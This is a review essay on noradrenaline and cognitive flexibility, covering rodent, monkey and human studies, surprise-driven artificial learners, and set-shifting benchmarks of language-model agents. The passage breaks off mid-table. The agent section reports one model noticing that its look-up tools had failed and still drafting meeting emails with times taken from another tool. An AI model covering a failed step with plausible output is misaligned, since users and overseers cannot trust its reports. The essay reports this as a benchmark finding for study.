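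McGaughy and colleagues also tested whether the rats had become distractible, and found that they ignored irrelevant stimuli as well as before. The researchers infer that the rats were instead too focused, which slowed their learning that a new dimension predicted food. This would happen if noradrenaline normally flattened the attention weights. But the evidence is indirect. Rats with unusually narrow attention might have ignored irrelevant stimuli better than healthy rats, and these rats did not.

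It is unclear why silencing slowed the first reversal when lesions left reversals intact. Damage confined to the medial prefrontal cortex would spare the orbitofrontal cortex, where noradrenaline helps rats adjust to reversals, but this doesn't explain the result of the fibre lesion, which affected the cortex more widely. Janitzky and colleagues suggest that surviving axons can sprout and receptors can adapt after a lesion, whereas brief silencing gives the brain little time to compensate.

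### Adding noradrenaline

If losing noradrenaline slows a shift, adding some might speed it up. Adaptive gain theory predicts that raising tonic LC activity just after a rule change will make an animal abandon the old rule sooner. *DREADD-mediated modulation of locus coeruleus inputs to mPFC improves strategy set-shifting* (Cope, Vazey and colleagues, 2019) tested this in rats that pressed one of two levers according to one rule and then had to learn another.

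An earlier doctoral thesis, *Aiming Attention Using Selective Stimulation of Locus Coeruleus* (Cope, 2014), gives more detail. Nine rats had a receptor that makes LC neurons more active when it binds CNO, and nine had an inert protein instead. Each rat received CNO in the medial prefrontal cortex at some shifts and a drug-free fluid at others.

Stimulating the LC terminals there reduced the number of trials the rats needed to learn the new rule. They made fewer regressive errors, in which a rat slips back to the old rule after it has started using the new one. But they made as many perseverative errors as before, so they did not abandon the old rule any sooner. Late in the shift, the rats were more likely to stick with a strategy that had just earned a reward. Early on, they were slightly less likely to change strategy after a failure.

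This is strong evidence against the idea that noradrenaline helps by making choices more random, at least in this region. A lower β would have made the rats less consistent once they had found the new rule, but they became more consistent. The result only partly fits a reset. Most versions of a reset predict faster commitment to the new rule, but a reset should also have reduced perseveration.

Stimulating the whole LC did not help, and it increased regressive errors. Cope suggests that the extra activity may also have reached memory regions and strengthened recall of the old rule. The receptor also reached only part of the LC in each rat, probably a part that varied from rat to rat. Either way, the benefit seems to depend on where noradrenaline rises. It doesn't seem to require precise timing, because CNO raises activity for minutes at a time, regardless of each trial's outcome.

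Raising noradrenaline release with the alpha-2 blocker atipamezole sped up both extradimensional shifts and reversals in rats doing a digging task. When researchers infused other blockers into the medial prefrontal cortex, an alpha-1 blocker removed atipamezole's benefit at the extradimensional shift but a beta blocker did not, so the extra noradrenaline apparently worked through alpha-1 receptors. Neither blocker slowed the shift in rats that had not received atipamezole. Clonidine, which lowers noradrenaline, also had no effect at any stage. Healthy rats may have enough noradrenaline to tolerate a modest loss, or clonidine may have reduced it too little to matter.

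The next table sets out what each manipulation did to each stage. A dash means that the experiment offers no comparison there.

| Manipulation | First discrimination | Reversal | Intradimensional shift | Extradimensional or strategy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC or its prefrontal terminals silenced in mice (Nigro and colleagues) | – | – | – | Slower |
| LC silenced on one side in mice (Janitzky and colleagues) | Slower | First one slower, later one unchanged | Unchanged | Slower |
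| Noradrenaline fibres to the cortex destroyed in rats | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slower |
| Prefrontal noradrenaline fibres destroyed in rats (Newman and colleagues) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slower |
| Prefrontal LC terminals stimulated in rats (Cope and colleagues) | – | – | – | Faster |
| Whole LC stimulated in rats (Cope and colleagues) | – | – | – | No faster |
| Atipamezole in rats | Unchanged | Faster | Unchanged | Faster |
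| Clonidine in rats | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The results in the last column are fairly consistent. Every experiment that silenced the LC or destroyed its fibres slowed the extradimensional shift, in two species and with several methods. The evidence on reversals is much less consistent. Two of the clearest results, both from the prefrontal terminals, come from experiments that tested only one kind of shift.

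### Pupils and blinks in people

Pajkossy, Szőllősi and colleagues (2018), in *Physiological Measures of Dopaminergic and Noradrenergic Activity During Attentional Set Shifting*, looked for signs of the same process in healthy people by measuring pupil size and blinking. The 48 students in the study chose between shapes with differently shaped holes. The outer shapes predicted reward for seven stages, and then the holes did. The extradimensional stage, where this switch happened, took 21 trials on average, while the others took about ten.

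People's pupils shrank steadily while they followed a learned rule, and widened after the rule changed. They widened after reversals as well as after shifts to new stimuli, so the response isn't specific to changes of dimension. This fits Yu and Dayan's idea of a general signal that the current rule no longer holds, but such a signal would not explain why extradimensional shifts are harder.

Blinking, which some researchers treat as a rough measure of dopamine activity, increased after shifts but not after reversals. The extra blinking could be a response to novelty rather than a marker of set-shifting, because the analysis combined the extradimensional shift with an intradimensional one, and both introduced new shapes.

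Pupil width before the task was the only pupil measure linked specifically to the extradimensional stage. Among the 42 people who reached that stage, those with wider pupils made fewer errors there (a correlation of −0.35), but not at earlier stages. The correlation is modest, and it concerns resting differences between people, not a signal that rises when the rule changes.

### Why more noradrenaline is not always better

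In *Noradrenergic alpha-2a Receptor Stimulation Enhances Prediction Error Signaling in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Hassani and Womelsdorf (2023) gave two monkeys guanfacine, which stimulates the alpha-2A receptor. The monkeys had to attend to whichever of two stimuli had the rewarded colour, which changed between blocks of trials. The researchers call this set-shifting, but it is a reversal within a single dimension because the monkeys only had to shift attention from one colour to another.

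The monkeys took about 16 trials to learn each new colour and learned it 3.2 trials sooner with guanfacine. Early in a block, the drug improved their accuracy in the two trials after an error by about 7 percentage points but did not significantly change their accuracy after a success. So it helped them learn from errors, since a general increase in randomness would not have made their choices after an error more accurate.

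Recordings from 1,157 neurons suggest how this could work. With guanfacine, activity followed negative prediction errors more closely in the anterior cingulate cortex and positive ones more closely in the striatum, while overall firing rates hardly changed. The effects were small and some only just reached significance, but they point to a stronger error term, r − Q, as the cause of the faster learning. In an earlier behavioural study, guanfacine also seemed to reduce the influence of features the monkeys were not attending to. This is the opposite of flattening the attention weights and could hinder a true extradimensional shift.

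The monkeys' pupils narrowed on guanfacine, which suggests that their LC neurons had become less active. The monkeys may therefore have become more flexible while releasing less noradrenaline. This is possible because guanfacine can reduce noradrenaline release by activating alpha-2A receptors on LC neurons, and still imitate part of noradrenaline's effect by activating the same receptors on neurons in the frontal cortex.

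A drug that mainly suppresses the LC should impair learning instead. In *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025) used clonidine to suppress the LC in animals that received less reward than they had learned to expect. They conclude that it impaired learning from negative prediction errors, which guanfacine seemed to improve in monkeys. The tasks and species differ, but the contrast shows why it matters where in the brain a drug acts.

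The effect of a drug also depends on how much noradrenaline an animal has to begin with. Newman and colleagues gave rats atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, at doses from 0.1 to 0.9 milligrams per kilogram. All the doses restored extradimensional shifting in rats with noradrenaline lesions, but the drug impaired it in healthy rats. An inverted-U relationship between noradrenaline and performance would explain this. Suppose healthy rats have a noradrenaline level of 1, which is best for performance, a lesion cuts the level to 0.3, and the drug doubles it. The drug would then raise lesioned rats to 0.6, closer to the best level, but push healthy rats past it to 2.

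The inverted U does not explain why atipamezole, which also raises noradrenaline, helped healthy rats at the same kind of shift. The drugs' different effects on receptors might explain it. Holland and colleagues describe alpha-1 and beta receptors as mainly excitatory and alpha-2 receptors as mainly inhibitory. Atipamezole blocks alpha-2 receptors, so the noradrenaline it releases acts on the other two kinds, whereas atomoxetine blocks none of the three. But guanfacine, which stimulates alpha-2A receptors, also sped up learning, though in a different task, so blocking alpha-2 receptors can't be the only way to increase flexibility.

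A model in which flexibility always increases with a single noradrenaline level can't reproduce these results. The inverted U can, but it is easy to apply after the fact, as with atomoxetine in people. A stricter test would be to measure noradrenaline in the medial prefrontal cortex first, then predict which animals a given dose would help and which it would impair.

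## Artificial agents with a surprise-driven control signal

Researchers who study animals have to infer how much noradrenaline reaches a brain region and what it does there. Programmers can read an artificial agent's surprise signal at every step, change which setting it controls, or switch it off. Experiments with these agents can test whether such a signal makes a learner more flexible and whether a simpler method would work as well, but they can't establish what the locus coeruleus does.

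Surprise signals are a fairly recent addition to artificial agents. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks in which a global signal controls how connections change, and reports that most of these signals imitate dopamine and reward.

Animals set a demanding standard for artificial agents. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) points out that animals often need only a couple of trials to learn a new rule, and that their performance tends to jump suddenly. They also keep trying other options while the rules are stable. When a response stops being rewarded, they suppress it without forgetting it, so they resume it quickly when the reward returns.

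### Two settings from one ensemble

Lee and colleagues call their agent Doya-DaYu, after Doya, Dayan and Yu. Besides making choices more random when the agent is uncertain, it adjusts the learning rate. It uses an ensemble, meaning several learners that each keep their own value estimates for the same options. For each option, E is the variance of the members' estimates. It is high when they disagree, and it stands for unexpected uncertainty. A is the variance of the rewards themselves, which stands for expected uncertainty. The two settings are

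α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average E over all options)

When the members agree, the agent treats errors as noise and barely changes its estimates. When they disagree, it learns faster and chooses more randomly. Doya had assigned the learning rate, α, to acetylcholine and the inverse temperature, β, to noradrenaline, but here the noradrenaline-like signal, E, affects both.

Suppose the ensemble has two members, and one option's rewards have averaged 3 with a variance of 1. The members' estimates of its value are 2.9 and 3.1, so E is 0.01 and α is about 0.01. A lucky reward of 4 then raises the average estimate only from 3 to 3.01. If the average E over all the options is 0.2, β is 5. When choosing between two options whose values differ by 1, the agent then picks the better one 99 per cent of the time.

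Now the context switches and the option pays −2 on average. Suppose after a few plays the members value it at 0 and 2, so E has risen to 1. The large errors look like noise, so they have also raised the agent's estimate of A, say to 4. The learning rate is now 0.2, and a payout of −2 lowers the average estimate from 1 to 0.4. If the average E is also 1, β is 1, and the agent picks the better of the two options only 73 per cent of the time.

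If the agent had known the true variance was still 1, its learning rate would have been 0.5 and its estimate would have fallen to −0.5. The formula for α therefore works best when the agent can tell a change from noise, which is the problem the two signals were meant to solve.

Another weakness of the formula for β is that it depends on the units of reward. If a programmer multiplied every payout by ten, E would grow a hundredfold and β would shrink a hundredfold, while the differences in value would grow only tenfold. In the example before the switch, the same agent would pick the better option 62 per cent of the time instead of 99, although nothing about the task had changed. The learning rate doesn't have this problem, because E and A grow together.

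### When every member is wrong

Disagreement is a good sign of error only if something makes the members' estimates differ. If both members learn from every payout at the same rate α, each update multiplies the gap between their estimates by 1 − α, whatever the payout. A surprising loss therefore lowers both estimates and brings them slightly closer together.

In the example, the first payout of −2 would reduce the gap from 0.2 to 0.198. If the agent updates A at a rate of 0.1, the error of −5 would raise the estimate of A from 1 to 3.4. The learning rate would then fall from 0.01 to 0.003 when it should rise. Similarly, when Yu and Dayan halved noradrenaline in a simulation, the model misclassified a change of context as an unreliable cue.

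In tests by Lee and colleagues, the learning rate and the randomness of choice spiked after context switches. The agent's members must therefore have differed in what they learned from, in how fast they learned or in some other way, but Lee and colleagues don't specify how in their description of the agent. This detail may matter more than the two formulas to anyone building a similar agent.

Even in a varied ensemble, members can't disagree about a feature that none of them represents. Suppose every member values the bowls in the digging task only by their digging medium. After an extradimensional shift to odour, every member eventually values both media at about 0.5. E falls towards zero while A settles at 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip. With an E of 0.001, the learning rate is 0.004 and β is 1,000. The agent barely learns and sticks to whichever medium has the slightly higher value,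 although it finds food on only half the trials. Ensemble disagreement could reveal this failure only if some members also represented odour.

### Five options and 210 runs

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a bandit task, in which it repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. The five options had average payouts from −5 to 5 and standard deviations of up to 2. After every 500 plays there was a 40 per cent chance that all the payouts would change, so each set of payouts lasted 1,250 plays on average. They ran the test with 210 random seeds and measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option.

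Doya-DaYu was compared with two other methods. Boltzmann choice is the softmax rule with a fixed β. Discounted-UCB adds a bonus to options the agent has tried less often, and gradually discounts old tries so that neglected options become attractive again. Doya-DaYu had more regret than these baselines early in a new context but less by the end, and its total regret over the whole test was lower.

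Doya-DaYu is better at settling on a good option than at reacting quickly. Its advantage appears over hundreds of plays, whereas the mice in Nigro and colleagues' study finished their extradimensional shift in 17 trials. Over a similar number of plays, the agent's extra exploration may still be reducing its reward.

The baselines were also at a disadvantage. The researchers tuned them for the lowest total regret, which gave the Boltzmann agent a β of 0.25. With five evenly spread options and perfect estimates, it would pick the best one only 39 per cent of the time. A fixed β has to stay low enough for the agent to detect changes, so almost any method that explored after a switch and then mostly chose the best option it had found would beat it late in a context. The tuned Discounted-UCB agent used the slowest discount available, 0.9999 per play. It still gives a result from 500 plays earlier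 95 per cent of its original weight, so it hardly forgets within a block.

Lee and colleagues didn't tune Doya-DaYu, which makes its result more impressive. They also tested a version that received the true variance of each option's payouts, and another that received both this variance and the true unexpected uncertainty. The more the agent knew, the better it did, so the two formulas are useful when their inputs are accurate. But the researchers calculated the true unexpected uncertainty from the agent's actual errors, after subtracting the noise, so they were in effect telling the second version how wrong it was. A real learner would have to find this out for itself.

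A further simulation shows a problem with using one signal to control both how randomly an agent chooses and how fast it learns. To imitate extra tonic noradrenaline, the researchers added a constant to the temperature, 1/β, of the fully informed agent in a two-option task with reversals. With this addition, the agent chose correctly 57.6 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent without it. The extra randomness didn't reliably speed up learning after a reversal, because more exploration reduced the agent's uncertainty, which lowered its learning rate. It did help when the researchers kept the learning rate fixed. Animals could have the same problem if a single chemical affected both randomness and learning rate.

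### Other reinforcement learners

The rule in Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, has no separate surprise signal. It multiplies each prediction error by p, the probability with which the agent chose that action:

Q ← Q + αp(r − Q)

Suppose rewards are +1 or −1 and α is 1. If an agent picks its favourite option with probability 0.9 and values it at 0.8, a failure lowers that value by 1.62. If the agent then wins on an option that it valued at 0 and chose with probability 0.05, the value of that option rises by only 0.05. The agent therefore abandons a favourite quickly but needs a lot of evidence before it adopts a new one. The researchers derived the rule from a model in which each neuron predicts its own activity, and the model does not include noradrenaline.

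The new rule was tested on a seven-option bandit in which the best option became the worst every 100 plays. The baseline was ordinary Q-learning with a fixed learning rate, tuned separately. Q-learning was ahead at first, but the new rule overtook it as the changes accumulated. The new rule did worse when there were many options, because the agent spent so long evaluating them that it sometimes failed to settle on one before the next change.

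This comparison is fairer than most because Chalmers and Luczak allowed the baseline learning rates as high as 2. However, they limited both agents to a β of at most 2. With β at 2, an agent with correct values would pick the best of the seven options a little under half the time, so a baseline with a higher β might have narrowed the gap.

Their second task was inspired by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A small neural network sorts points into classes, and every 100 steps the classes exchange labels. The network with the new rule adapted better than a conventional one when there were few classes, and worse when there were many. But the same features identify each group of points throughout, so the task is a reversal with several options, whereas the card test requires switching to a different feature, such as from colour to shape.

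Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, drew directly on adaptive gain theory. The agent keeps a running average of its bad surprises, which the paper calls stress:

stress ← 0.95 × stress + 0.05 × max(0, −prediction error)

Stress raises the learning rate to as much as six times its base value. Unexpectedly good outcomes count as zero, whereas the cortex-projecting LC neurons in Su and colleagues' mice fired most after unexpected rewards. A separate signal controls exploration and rises when the agent fails to predict what its action will do. A high value makes choices less random, which is the opposite of surprise's effect in Doya-DaYu.

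In the main test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, gravity tripled and the pole became twice as heavy. The agent recovered in 45 attempts, while a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), never did. But PPO's learning rate had by then decayed to about a thirtieth of its usual starting value. An agent that can hardly learn any more will fail after any large change, so PPO's failure is weak evidence for the value of a surprise signal.

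A version of the agent without the effect of stress also failed, which is better evidence because its learning rate apparently stayed at the base value. But after the change, stress settled at about 4 instead of coming back down, which kept the learning rate near its maximum for the rest of the test. The experiment still needs a comparison with an agent whose learning rate was six times higher all along. Tiwari also describes a task in which a red and a blue key swap values, but reports no results for it. Each result is an average over only five random seeds.

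The explorer in Vieira (2026), in *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity*, doesn't refer to noradrenaline at all. Its signal is incoherence, I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between where the agent is inclined to go and what its circumstances currently favour. The amount of exploration is proportional to

I × exp(−I / I₀) × overlap

where the overlap measures how much the two distributions still have in common. The first two factors together peak when I equals I₀. At four times that level they are down to a fifth of the peak, and the overlap shrinks as well. A moderate surprise therefore makes this agent explore, but a very large one may not.

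Vieira tested the agent in a grid of four rooms, with a reward that moved to a different room every 200 steps. The agent recovered from each move faster than ordinary Q-learning, but the paper gives no figures for the difference. The Q-learning baseline explored at random on 30 per cent of steps at first, and this share fell towards 1 per cent on a fixed schedule. Like the pole-balancing baseline, it was set up for an environment that stops changing.

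A later experiment used a stronger baseline. A simulated walker learned with PPO, either alone or with a bonus reward derived from incoherence and novelty. When gravity changed, the average score was 45 with the bonus and −20 without it, but the advantage is uncertain because the standard deviations were 80 and 37. The two versions scored about the same once gravity returned to normal.

### Gain driven by uncertain outputs

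When a neural network that learns tasks one after another starts a new task, its accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply before it recovers. Researchers call this the stability gap. It happens even when the training data still include all the old examples, so missing data can't be the only cause.

Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, tried to reduce the gap with a noradrenaline-like signal. It is the entropy H of the network's output probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its bets over several answers. After each batch of examples, the signal changes the network's gain g:

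g ← γg + (1 − γ)g₀ + ηH

Here g₀ is the resting gain, set to 1, γ is 0.9, and η sets the strength of entropy's effect on the gain. With an η of 0.4, a steady entropy of 0.1 holds the gain at 1.4. If entropy then jumps to 0.5, the gain rises to 1.56 after one batch and would eventually reach 3 if the network stayed that uncertain. As the network learns the new task, entropy falls and the gain declines.

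Gain multiplies the strength of the network's connections while the network processes an example. It also speeds up learning, because the effective size of each training step grows with the square of the gain. The table shows the average stability gap as a fraction of the network's accuracy before the new task. Plain gradient descent adjusts connections in small steps that reduce error, momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, and Adam adjusts the step size for each connection.

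| What each new task brings | Entropy-driven gain | Plain gradient descent | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| New objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.134 | 0.241 | 0.425 | 0.310 |
| New objects (mini-ImageNet) | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.384 |
| The same digits, rotated | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.092 |
| New examples of known categories | 0.224 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.256 |

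The signal had a large advantage over momentum and Adam in most tests, and its final accuracy was within one percentage point of the best method's in every test. Its advantage over plain gradient descent was much smaller and disappeared for rotated digits. Momentum seems to cause much of the gap with momentum and Adam, because it keeps moving the network in a direction that no longer suits the data.

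To find out how the signal works, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues applied it directly to the learning rate and left out its effect on gain. This version learned new digits well but had the largest stability gap of the versions they compared. A faster learning rate was therefore not enough, and the change in gain, which alters how the network processes each example, must also have mattered. This is some of the best evidence that it matters where a surprise signal acts.

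Another version kept the gain at 1 throughout. It had small gaps but learned new tasks slowly. This result is less informative because with a constant gain the method is plain gradient descent, presumably at the learning rate of 0.01 that the researchers chose for the full method. Their separate gradient descent baseline used a rate ten times as high.

Entropy measures how unsure the network is before it sees the correct label, so it can miss a change that makes confident answers wrong. If a network gives 99 per cent probability to one of two labels and the labels then swap, the correct label carries a Shannon surprise of 6.6 bits, but the entropy of the output stays at 0.08 bits. The signal would rise only after training had reduced the network's confidence. The published tests avoid this problem because each new task brings unfamiliar images, which can make the network unsure immediately.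 Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues suggest reversal learning as a future test.

Their signal also has the opposite effect on choice from the one in Doya-DaYu. In the digit network, gain acts on all three layers of connections, so a gain of 1.5 multiplies the inputs to the final softmax by about 3.4, which is equivalent to raising β by that factor. Both designs draw on the idea that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, but the theory evidently allows either effect, since uncertainty makes outputs more random in Doya-DaYu and less random in the digit network.

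### A controller that learns its own signal

Instead of choosing the signal by hand, a designer can let a network learn one. In Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, a controller adjusts every neuron of a main network. A second copy of the network changes slowly and preserves an average of past connections. For each neuron, the controller sets how strongly the main and the slow connections count:

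connections used = a × main connections + b × slow connections

It also adjusts the shape of the neuron's response and adds an offset to its output. The controller and the main network learn together through ordinary training, and the system receives no signal marking the start of a task.

In one test, the network had to memorise arbitrary labels for images, and the labels changed with every task. At each change, errors jumped, the controller's activity rose, and the average size of *a* fell, so the main network's connections had less influence. This looks like a learned version of network reset, because the system weakens its current solution when that solution stops working.

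The controller receives the images and a summary of each neuron's past activity, but not the labels or the errors. It can respond to new labels only because large errors cause large training updates, which change the controller. The rise in its activity may therefore be a by-product of those updates rather than a sign that it has detected a change. Holding its output constant for the first part of each task would show whether the response helps.

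Over the whole sequence of tasks with arbitrary image labels, the system averaged 65 per cent accuracy, against 38 per cent for the best of the four main competing methods. When the images stayed the same and the classes exchanged labels, which is closer to a reversal, the figures were 93 and 90 per cent. Most of the system's advantage came from what it carried over from earlier tasks, since it didn't learn unusually fast from scratch.

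Removing the setting a reduced performance the most. Performance also fell sharply when each neuron learned its own settings without a controller. When Razavi Rohani and colleagues compared controllers, two designs that applied the same learned function to every neuron reached about 70 per cent over the last tenth of the tasks, while one without this sharing reached 48 per cent. The benefit apparently came from a shared rule that gave each neuron different settings. This is closer to the specialised LC projections that recent recordings suggest than to a uniform broadcast, but it isn't evidence about noradrenaline, since the paper draws on neuromodulation only in general terms.

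### Agents that detect a change and start again

Engineers can solve the slot-machine, or bandit, problem without reference to the brain. Lee and colleagues note that unexpected uncertainty is closely related to change-point detection, which designers often use for bandits whose payouts change. A common design has an ordinary learner, a change detector for each option and a rule that makes the agent try every option occasionally. When a detector finds a change, the agent deletes its old estimates and starts again.

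A simple change detector for the machine that pays out 80 per cent of the time could keep a score that rises by one point after each loss and falls by one after each win, but never drops below zero. If the payout rate can only change to 20 per cent, a loss is four times as likely after the change as before it, so each point represents a fourfold increase in the odds of a change. This ratio is the Bayes-factor surprise for a learner given the new payout rate in advance.

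| Points needed for an alarm | Average plays between false alarms | Average plays to detect a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 560 | 6 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 8 |

Waiting for one more point makes false alarms about four times rarer and delays detection by less than two plays. Regular sampling also lets the agent notice when the neglected machine improves while its favourite's rewards stay the same. Trying the neglected machine once every 20 plays loses about 0.03 rewards per play while nothing changes.

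The design has the same three steps as the noradrenaline theory, with the alarm as the global signal, and it closely resembles Yu and Dayan's threshold rule. An agent based on noradrenaline would have to beat a well-tuned agent with this design to show that the biology adds something useful. None of the four reinforcement learners was compared with such an agent. The most similar baseline, Discounted-UCB, forgets gradually and has no alarm.

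Two results from neural networks come closer to this comparison. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues cleared the stored momentum, and Adam's running averages, at every task switch. This often reduced the stability gap, but entropy-driven gain still did better, even though the resets were perfectly timed. Razavi Rohani and colleagues' system adapted faster than MAML, a method that returns to a specially prepared set of connections at the start of each task. Adjusting a learner can therefore work better than resetting part of it. But each study tested a particular kind of reset, and neither shows that an agent needs a noradrenaline-like signal.

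A full restart discards rules that may become useful again. Chalmers and Luczak mention earlier agents that avoided this by storing several models of the world and switching between them when recent experience indicated a change.

On this evidence, the noradrenaline theory has given designers ideas, but agents based on it haven't been shown to work better than plain change detection. Its most promising idea is that surprise should act on gain, since the version that changed only the learning rate did clearly worse. But that result concerns a temporary loss of old skills while the old answers stay correct, whereas an animal that meets a rule change needs to stop giving the old answer.

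### No test of an extradimensional shift

Mei and colleagues list set-shifting among the animal tests that resemble continual learning in networks. For each agent, the next table shows what changed in the main tests and what the researchers compared the agent with.

| Agent | What changed | Main comparison | Nearest animal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doya-DaYu (Lee and colleagues) | Payouts of five options | Tuned Boltzmann choice and Discounted-UCB | Reversal |
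| Errors scaled by choice probability (Chalmers and Luczak) | Payouts of options, labels of classes | Tuned conventional learners | Reversal |
| Stress-driven learning rate (Tiwari) | Gravity and weight of a pole | PPO with a decayed learning rate | None |
| Incoherence-driven explorer (Vieira) | Location of the reward | Q-learning with fading exploration | Moving the food in a maze |
| Entropy-driven gain (Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues) | New classes or new kinds of image | Three standard training methods | Learning new discriminations while old ones stay valid |
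| Learned controller (Razavi Rohani and colleagues) | Labels, classes or the order of pixels | Other methods for continual learning | Reversal, when classes exchange labels |

None of these is a true extradimensional shift. The closest is a task that Lee and colleagues describe but report no results for. An agent would move through a maze of rooms, each containing a gold and a silver key. One pixel in a row shown with the maze would indicate which key to take. From time to time, a different pixel would become informative, so the agent would have to attend to something it had learned to ignore. But the layout of the rooms would change at the same time, making it hard to tell slow set-shifting from difficulty learning a new maze.

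Restarting would not automatically solve an extradimensional shift either, because deleting an agent's values for the digging media would not make it attend to odour. The alarm would also have to reset the attention weights. With equal weights, an agent that first found a reward in coarse shavings scented with turmeric would credit both features equally, and the next trial that paired turmeric with fine shavings would show which one mattered. The agent would have no old estimates for the new materials, so it would only need a detector that tracks its overall success rate.

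A useful experiment would therefore give this simple agent and a noradrenaline-inspired one the same intradimensional and extradimensional shifts, with the order of the dimensions counterbalanced. It should also include a copy of the second agent that receives equally strong signals at random times. If that copy shifted just as fast as the original, the benefit would come from extra learning or exploration in general, not from the timing of the surprise signal.

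## Set-shifting tests of language models and tool-using agents

Large language models make a useful comparison because they have no part built to imitate noradrenaline. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its connections stay fixed after training, and it produces each reply from the conversation so far. If it adapts to a rule change during a conversation, it does so without adjusting a learning rate.

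### Tools that silently stop working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) had language models work as scheduling assistants. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that passes it instructions, tools and a record of earlier steps. A simulated user kept asking for meetings, and the agent had to find a free time and draft an email. It had 15 tools for looking up free times, in three groups of five. The tools had different names but did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a failure message with no details.

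Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. Ye announced none of the changes. All three continuations started from the same history, which is impossible to arrange with a mouse.

The table shows the percentage of the next 25 turns on which each agent completed its task, averaged over 16 runs. To complete the task, an agent had to use at least one working look-up tool and the other tools the job required.

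| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

In a smaller test with six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99 per cent of turns after the change to C. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores describe agents of mid-2026.

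Completing tasks can make an agent look more flexible than it is. An agent that called all three groups on every turn would complete every task without learning anything, and GPT-5.5 partly did this. After the change to C, it used all three groups on 51 per cent of turns, and only a quarter of its look-up calls went to C. Ye's main score penalises this by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25. GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than DeepSeek but averaged 0.14 on this score, compared with DeepSeek's 0.38.

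Neither measure records which tool the agent tried first on each turn, which would be the closest equivalent to choosing a card. An agent that starts with B, fails and then finds C gets the same scores as one that starts with C and then tries B anyway.

Ye counts a return to the old group, B, as perseveration only if the agent had settled on it, meaning that at least 80 per cent of its calls went to B in the five turns before the change. DeepSeek met this condition in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In those runs, Gemini did not call C on 71 per cent of turns after C became the working group, and it went back to B on 93 per cent of the turns when it missed C. DeepSeek missed C on 36 per cent of turns and went back to B on all of them. These agents perseverated in much the same sense as an animal does. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures came from never having adopted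 the previous rule.

### Noticing a failure without looking elsewhere

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they often noticed the failures but still did not switch. In one run, DeepSeek had used group A from the start and never switched to B. When C became the working group, DeepSeek noted that its look-ups had all failed, then drafted the email using times that a supporting tool had returned. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. This also shows a weakness in the task, because the agent could write a plausible email without a working look-up tool. Failure therefore had little consequence for the agent, whereas a mouse that digs in the wrong bowl gets no food.

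In another run, MiMo had been using both A and B. At the change to C, its look-up calls rose from three to eight, but all eight went to A and B, the tools it already knew. A surprise signal that only increased activity, or made choices among familiar options more random, could have the same effect.

Ye tested whether clearer feedback would help by replacing the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Scores barely changed on the sequence tested, going from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and staying at about 0.35 for DeepSeek. The new message was used in only five runs with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek, but these runs gave no evidence that the agents had simply missed the change.

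A short instruction made far more difference. It told the agent to reuse whichever tool had last worked, switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini hardly improved, scoring 0.15 and 0.32 with the instruction. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore follow the changes without any new connections or extra randomness, but did not do so by default. But the instruction gave them the strategy, so the result doesn't show that they would have worked it out themselves.

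How an agent understands the task also affects how many tool groups it uses. In two other settings, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service. Agents used fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched comparisons when the groups were described as rivals. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from using all five to using about one. Some of the mixing in the main test may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether the tools were interchangeable, rather than an inability to drop an old rule.

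The test is easier than most animal tasks in one respect, because working tools never fail and a single failure therefore proves that something has changed. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability random in future tests. The task also resembles a reversal among three options more than an extradimensional shift, because the agent never has to attend to a different kind of feature.

### Card sorting with and without written reasoning

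Studies that gave language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test appear to contradict each other. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) reported in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* that three models matched or beat people. The models sorted 64 cards, and the rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. Even a perfect sorter would normally complete only five rules, because a sixth would take at least 65 cards. The table gives the average number of rules each model completed over ten runs. The 30 human participants averaged 4.7.

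| Model | Text, with reasoning | Images, with reasoning | Text, answer only | Images, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
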